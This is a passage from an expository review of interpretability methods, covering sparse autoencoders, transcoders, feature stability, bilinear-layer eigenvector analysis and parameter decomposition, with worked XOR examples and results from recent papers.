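Five units form ten pairs, so the last arrangement uses every pair once. Selective and mixed units can occur in the same network, as the second row shows. These results are the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, and the task doesn't need the hidden ReLU, so the exact boundaries probably mean little for real networks.

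A mixed unit isn't proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a language model with one on/off unit and four features that never occur together, each requiring a different next word. If the unit detects only one feature, three words are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit detects either of two features, two words are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, even though the model doesn't store features in overlapping directions.

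Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on the features one starts from. *The Tangled Web They Weave* points out that ReLU(x + y) is mixed if the features are the signs of x and y, but selective if one rotates the coordinates. Similarly, h1 in the XOR network mixes x1 and x2, but it reliably detects whether at least one input is on.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network nobody knows W, so the directions have to come from the activations. A sparse autoencoder looks for them by learning to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

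1. Run the language model on a large amount of text, and record the layer's activations a at every token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Calculate the feature activations f = ReLU(We(a − bd) + be), with as many features as the user chooses.
3. Rebuild the layer's activations as â = Wd f + bd. Each column of Wd has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust the weights and biases to reduce ‖a − â‖² + λ Σi f(i). The second term penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for each token.
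5. From time to time, find features that have stopped responding and reset them to match activations that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

The penalty makes the problem solvable, but it can also lead to the wrong answer. In the pentagon, setting features 1 and 3 to 1 gives exactly the same activations as setting feature 2 to 0.618. The penalty is 2λ in the first case and 0.618λ in the second, so training favours feature 2 even when features 1 and 3 are the true cause. This preference is reasonable only because features rarely coincide in this way.

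Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 ReLU units in a language model with a single transformer block. They used 8 billion lists of activations and tried between 512 and 131,072 features, concentrating on a run with 4,096.

The display for each feature shows text excerpts at different levels of activation, a histogram of the activations, and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. Underlining marks the tokens that the model predicts better or worse with the feature switched off. A reader can therefore compare what triggers the feature with what it does. Its effects on the predictions are independent evidence, because the autoencoder never receives the model's output during training.

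One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Switching the feature off mainly harms predictions of Arabic text. No single unit matches the feature. Its direction has sizeable weights on 27 units, and the unit with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

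Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Bricken and colleagues also rated a random sample. One of them scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and units, without knowing which were features and which were units. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. A score above 8 meant the feature seemed quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The ratings cover weak activations as well as strong ones, which is an advantage over top examples alone, but they come from one person on the research team. In an automated test, a language model read a description of each feature or unit and had to identify which tokens it promotes. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%.

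They also ran the same procedure on a copy of the language model with shuffled weights. The procedure still produced many features that responded to single tokens, such as "file", but the other features made little sense. A feature that responds to one token is therefore weak evidence of anything the model learned.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does with them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains it on the layer's input x to reduce

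‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σi z(i)

where z = ReLU(Wenc x + benc) gives the feature activations and TC(x), the transcoder's output, is a weighted sum of them plus a bias. One can then follow how features in one layer contribute to those in the next without going through the original units.

Displays of transcoder features remain a standard tool in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each and labels features by hand from such displays. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, which predict a feature's contribution to its own MLP layer and all later ones.

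Some evidence favours transcoders over sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoder features generally had higher automated interpretability scores at the same reconstruction error. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on an MLP whose output is, by design, a sum of a few known directions. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions were closer to the true ones. But that MLP has exactly the form a transcoder assumes, which an ordinary MLP may not have.

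The XOR network shows what can go wrong. Consider this transcoder:

z1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

z2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = z1 + z2

The transcoder gives the right output for all four inputs and never has more than one active feature. Its displays would have clear labels, "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on". But the real hidden layer has the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it cannot distinguish them. The two networks also respond differently to small changes in the input. At (0.8, 0.1), the real network's slope is (1, 1) and the transcoder's is (1, −1).

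### Features that are single units after all

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) made this comparison on real language models, measuring the similarity between the slopes of an MLP layer and those of its transcoder. A similarity of 1 means the slopes have the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity was only about 0.3. Almost all of it came from features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single unit. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

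Such matches were common in the 13 transcoders they examined. In the late layers of the Gemma models, the matches made up between 6% and 37% of the features, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Neel Nanda had earlier replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and found that only 4% of the features were well explained by a single unit, while 92% were spread over many units. His result may look so different from the high percentages because he counted features rather than how often they were active. The models and methods differ too.

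*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly shows, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski, that in some settings one can trace a model's behaviour through its original units as compactly and faithfully as through learned features.

This doesn't make every unit selective. When Shabalin and Piotrowski treated a unit's positive and negative activations as separate features and kept only the strongest activations for each token, units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Over the full range of activation, units were clearly harder to interpret, as one would expect from earlier studies of top-activating images.

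Transcoders also found things that no unit detects. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the unit that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and almost never for units. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three mixed units were active, while the transcoder had features specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself represents these finer features, and the XOR transcoder shows why that doubt is reasonable.

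### Features that split or fail to reappear

The number of features that a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how many the user asks for. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A larger run had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues see a small set of features as a summary of a larger one. That is a fair defence of the displays, but it means that a layer may have no single correct number of features.

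Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe how a feature such as "starts with the letter L" may fail to activate on "lion" because a feature for that word activates instead. A display of the general feature would then show an odd exception caused by the autoencoder rather than the network. They found no sign of this in MLP layers, but note that the available test may not suit such layers. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions nested dictionaries as one remedy that reduces the problem in artificial data.

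Paulo and Belrose's main finding is that autoencoders differing only in their random starting weights can learn largely different features. They trained pairs of such autoencoders and matched up the features. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features had a close counterpart in the other run, compared with 42% for a smaller model. Many of the features without a counterpart still had good explanations, so a feature with a clear display may not appear in a second run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

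Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that almost never reappeared damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. As a group, these unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, which seems similar to describing one plane with different pairs of axes. However, the main experiments used the running total to which every layer adds its output, not an MLP layer.

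For MLP layers, Shabalin and Piotrowski report less encouraging results. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared after retraining from different starting weights, and 7,600 of those matched a single unit. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared. That is only slightly more than the number of units in the original layer, which is 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately.

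### Reconstruction error and simple baselines

No autoencoder rebuilds a layer perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's 512 activations with values rebuilt from 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. They warn against reading 79% as the share of the layer they had explained, because the rest may consist of a very large number of rare features, and some of the features they found are not interpretable.

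Newer designs reduce the error, but that alone doesn't improve the displays. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version in which the penalty no longer makes all feature activations too small. It rebuilt activations more accurately, but human raters found its features about as interpretable as before. The survey also reports that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in very wide autoencoders can end up dead, compared with 7% in a run with countermeasures and 16 million features.

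Reducing reconstruction error can even be the wrong goal. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest unit activations and trained a simple linear correction for them. Their method reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. Part of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

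Learned features have also done poorly against simple methods at detecting a known property. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression, a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to transcoders for eight models, and the original units did at least as well every time. Defenders of learned features can reply that these tests require someone to name the property in advance, whereas learned features can reveal properties nobody had thought to look for, such as base64 that encodes ordinary text. The tests can also overrate units, which scored 0.988 out of 1 at detecting the two-word phrases even though the examples that activated them most strongly almost never contained those phrases.

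Better dictionaries would still list the active features without explaining how the layer's weights produce them, a gap that Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

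## Reading features from the weights alone: bilinear networks

Each unit in a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. The multiplication makes the layer nonlinear without a ReLU or sigmoid, and it is simple enough that one can work out from the weights alone which input patterns raise or lower each output. Pearce and colleagues used this property to visualise what image classifiers had learned and to trace a calculation inside a small language model.

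### From two weighted sums to a set of patterns

The layer has two weight matrices of the same shape, W and V:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, so the first entry of Wx is multiplied by the first entry of Vx, and so on. Many current language models use gated layers, which differ from bilinear layers only in that one of the two factors passes through a nonlinear function before the multiplication.

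Take one unit, whose weights are the row w of W and the row v of V. Multiplying out its two sums gives

(w·x)(v·x) = Σi Σj w(i) v(j) x(i) x(j)

Every term is the product of two inputs and a fixed coefficient. The coefficients form a square table called the interaction matrix, with w(i)v(j) in row i and column j. Each output of the network is a weighted sum of units, so its interaction matrix Q is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices.

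Part of this matrix has no effect on the output. The entries at (i, j) and (j, i) both multiply x(i)x(j), so only their sum matters. For example, the product x1x2 can be represented by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) or the one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Replacing both entries with their average gives a symmetric matrix, with rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), that computes the same function. The part removed is antisymmetric, meaning that its mirrored entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, so their contributions cancel for every input.

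An eigenvector of Q is a direction e that the matrix only stretches, so that Qe = λe. The number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. With each scaled to length 1, the output is

y = Σi λ(i) (e(i)·x)²

The formula rewrites the layer exactly. Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, squares the match, and multiplies it by that pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with positive eigenvalues raise the output and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. No term mixes two patterns, so one can sort the patterns by the size of their eigenvalues and look at them one at a time.

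### XOR with one unit

A bilinear layer can compute XOR with a single unit that has the weights (1, −1) in both W and V:

y = (x1 − x2)²

The interaction matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.71, −0.71). The other eigenvector, (0.71, 0.71), has eigenvalue 0 because raising both inputs by the same amount doesn't change the output. One picture with a positive pixel and a negative pixel therefore describes the whole function, and the layer responds when its two inputs differ. Either pixel can be the positive one, since squaring removes the sign.

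The picture describes these particular weights, and other weights can give the same four answers. With biases, a bilinear unit can also compute

y = (x1 + x2)(2 − x1 − x2)

This unit adds its inputs instead of comparing them. Its squared part, −(x1 + x2)², has the eigenvalue −2 and the eigenvector (0.71, 0.71). At (0.5, 0.5), the first unit gives 0 and this one gives 1. Testing the four XOR inputs would not reveal this difference, but the eigenvectors show it clearly.

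The same method can include biases by treating them, as in a Hinton diagram, as weights from an extra input that is always 1. This adds one row and one column to the interaction matrix.

### Strokes and edges

The image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues pass the pixels through a linear layer, a bilinear layer and then a linear output layer. Each class has its own interaction matrix. Because the first layer is linear, one can draw each eigenvector of that matrix as an image, with blue for positive pixels and red for negative ones.

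For MNIST, the leading eigenvectors show strokes of the digit or a rough version of the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors match the top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two match the lower part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally match strokes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. For Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. The squared formula suits edge detection because an image that is bright on only one side of the edge gives a strong match, while equal brightness on both sides cancels out, as in XOR.

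Looking at only the top picture can still mislead. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, the three images that best matched the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s, much as h2 cancels h1 in the XOR network.

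Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are non-negligible, so few pictures are needed. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across five training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This is better evidence than a single set of attractive pictures, though it covers only small networks on easy images.

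### Stray pixels and added noise

The pictures were less clear in networks trained without special measures, because the eigenvectors had large values at isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have any ink. Pearce and colleagues took these values as signs of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned chance details of its training images.

They tested this by building a disturbance from the eigenvectors and adding it only to pixels used in fewer than 1% of images. The network then misclassified many digits, and it mistook them for the target digit more often than when they randomly shuffled the disturbance. The stray pixels were therefore a real weakness of the network rather than a fault in the drawing.

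Adding random noise to the training images removed most of the stray pixels and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images did not remove the stray pixels. In earlier experiments by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, adding noise at every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the eigenvectors even cleaner, but accuracy fell back to its original level.

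The readable pictures thus come from networks trained to be readable, which is a limitation when examining an existing network. Unlike a smoothness penalty in activation maximisation, which changes only the picture, the training noise changes the network itself, and the eigenvectors describe the resulting network.

### A labelling rule recovered from the weights

In 2023, Stephen Casper set a public challenge to work out the hidden rule behind a network's labels, a harder test than drawing familiar digits. The network labelled an MNIST image "true" if it resembled one particular image of a 1, or the negative of that image, and "false" otherwise. The researchers who had previously solved the challenge combined several methods and needed the original data and a hint.

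Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the target image. This single pattern covered both halves of the rule because inputs that match the red regions and inputs that match the blue regions give the same squared value. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data, and they disappeared under stronger regularisation.

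The result shows that the method can recover a rule without using any images, but it did not solve the original challenge because the original network was not bilinear. The rule also suits the method unusually well, because an eigenvector computes a squared match with one pattern. Even so, the network needed biases to learn a good threshold between "true" and "false".

### Features in language models

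Unlike the ten outputs of a digit classifier, the outputs of a layer in the middle of a language model have no obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as the directions to explain. The method then depends on data as well as weights, because an autoencoder learns its features from recorded activations.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One feature in the fifth layer is active after words such as "not" and "never", and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its interaction matrix resembles an AND gate. The strongest entries pair a feature for negation with a feature that promotes negative words, and neither feature has much effect alone.

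The eigenvalues have the pattern expected of an AND gate. For the product x1x2, they are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). One input alone matches both eigenvectors equally, so the two terms cancel, but two inputs together match only the first. In the language model, the two eigenvalues that stood out were 0.62 and −0.66. An estimate using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 over the inputs where the feature was active.

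Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In a wider test on three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. The test counted only inputs that activated the feature, so it doesn't show how often the estimate would wrongly predict activity. The result also depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

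Another limitation is that the eigenvectors of a matrix are at right angles to each other. Features in overlapping directions, such as five arrows pointing from the centre of a pentagon to its corners, can't all be eigenvectors, so a single eigenvector may mix several features or show only part of one. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes language-model activations with quadratic features that can cover several dimensions. Individual directions differed between autoencoders, but the space they covered was stable.

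### The price of a different architecture

The method requires a bilinear network, which few people use. Pearce and colleagues compared small language models that differed only in whether their layers were bilinear. The bilinear model needed about 6% more training data than one with the gated layers now in common use, but for the same training time their losses were almost equal (1.337 and 1.336).

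They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gated layers during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. But conversion changes the weights, so pictures of the converted model may not describe the original.

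### More than one layer

With two bilinear layers, the output contains products of up to four inputs, and with three layers, up to eight. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg handled this by working backwards, treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output to explain with its own set of first-layer eigenvectors. For layers of 300 units, this gives up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer patterns for each digit, and every further layer multiplies the number by 300.

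*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids this growth. It ranks the directions in each hidden layer by their effect on the weights of the whole network and discards the least important. In a three-layer classifier for house numbers, it could discard about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

In what remained, about 90% of the interactions by size in the first two bilinear layers were between a pattern and the constant input, which makes those layers almost linear. Most of the nonlinear computation happened in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, which gave clear pictures of all ten digits. Examining each layer separately did not reveal this structure.

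The shortcut works only when the early layers are nearly linear, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder. Their networks with one to four layers were between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks (85.4% against 87.3% with three layers), although they describe the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks.

The same algebra can be used to compare two deep bilinear networks without running either. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarity score that excludes the antisymmetric parts, because these differ between networks that compute the same function. The score is 1 if the two functions are equal apart from a positive factor.

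To test the new score, they trained a house-number classifier with a backdoor. A tenth of the training images carried a small black diamond and the label 9, whatever digit they showed. Comparing the network's outputs on clean images before and after this training did not reveal the change, but the score detected it and located it in the output for 9. This is an advantage over methods that need examples, because someone without images containing the diamond would not see the backdoor in a table of activations. But the score only detects a change, so it requires a clean copy of the network for comparison.

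### Approximating an ordinary ReLU network

For a network that is not bilinear, one can find the quadratic function closest to it and draw that function's eigenvectors. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for this closest quadratic when the network is an MLP with one hidden layer. The formulas assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, so they need only the means and covariances of the data.

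On MNIST, the best quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variation in a ReLU network's outputs. During training, the leading eigenvector for the digit 3 gradually turned from noise into a recognisable 3. It was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, it showed artefacts as the network began to overfit.

Belrose and Rigg also tested a simpler, linear approximation, which depends on only ten pixel patterns. When they removed all ten from every image, the original network's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, although people could still read the digits. This is strong evidence that the network uses those patterns, but the experiment didn't test the eigenvectors of the quadratic.

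The XOR network shows why one has to check how well the quadratic fits. If x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal, the best quadratic explains only about 29% of the variation in y. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (0.71, 0.71), which is correct, since the network depends only on x1 + x2. But the quadratic is smooth, so it can't reproduce the sharp ridge at x1 + x2 = 1.

Size is another obstacle. An MNIST image has 307,720 products of two pixels, too many to solve for exactly with realistic data, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler assumption about the inputs and refined the answer by gradient descent. Using products of three inputs is infeasible for networks of practical size. They acknowledge that the method alone can do little if the best quadratic matches the network poorly.

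### Splitting an ordinary network's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and its nonlinear functions, and looks for a useful way to divide its weights. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple parts:

W = Σc u(c) r(c)ᵀ

A part measures how far the layer's input points in the direction r and adds the result to the output along the direction u. The input weights of the XOR network are all 1, so they form a single part with r = (1, 1) and u = (1, 1). This part computes x1 + x2 and passes the sum to both hidden units.

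There are endless ways to divide a matrix, so the method needs a criterion. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed dividing it so that each input needs only a few of the parts, and used gradients to estimate which ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argued that these estimates are often poor and removed parts at random instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test stricter by searching during training for the combination of full and partial removals that does the most damage. If the removed parts are unnecessary for an input, even this combination should leave the output unchanged.

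Partial removals matter because removing a part completely can make it look unnecessary when it isn't. At the XOR input (1, 1), removing the only part completely leaves both hidden units at zero and the output at 0, which is still the right answer. Removing half of it gives the hidden units pre-activations of 1 and 0, and the output rises to 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, and each position in the text needed an average of 205 of them. When they made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever more were available, so parameter decomposition seems to avoid the problem of features that keep splitting.

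The parts reproduce the model only roughly. The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the necessary parts were switched on, which is about where the original model was after 12% of its training. The outputs also changed drastically when the search for damaging removals ran for 160 steps instead of 20. Some parts labelled unnecessary therefore still matter in certain combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the parts should not be completely resistant to such a search.

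Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the parts are useful for changing a model. One part in the third layer was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. When they replaced its output direction with the one for the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They call the example cherry-picked, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. Still, the edit needed no further training, and its success supports their description of the part.

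Larger models are more difficult. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested the method on one weight matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A language model was given five texts and had to pick the one that did not activate a given part. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper's own method ties each part to a feature of the activations and requires the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix, not just that of the whole model. With this method, the language model succeeded 62% of the time, and the parts were active together much less often.

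Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests, so their parts may be easier to label but less independent. Neither method explains what happens when several parts feed into the same nonlinear unit. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which parts influence which, but they acknowledge that these traces don't give the function that connects them, whereas in a bilinear layer the interaction matrix is that function.
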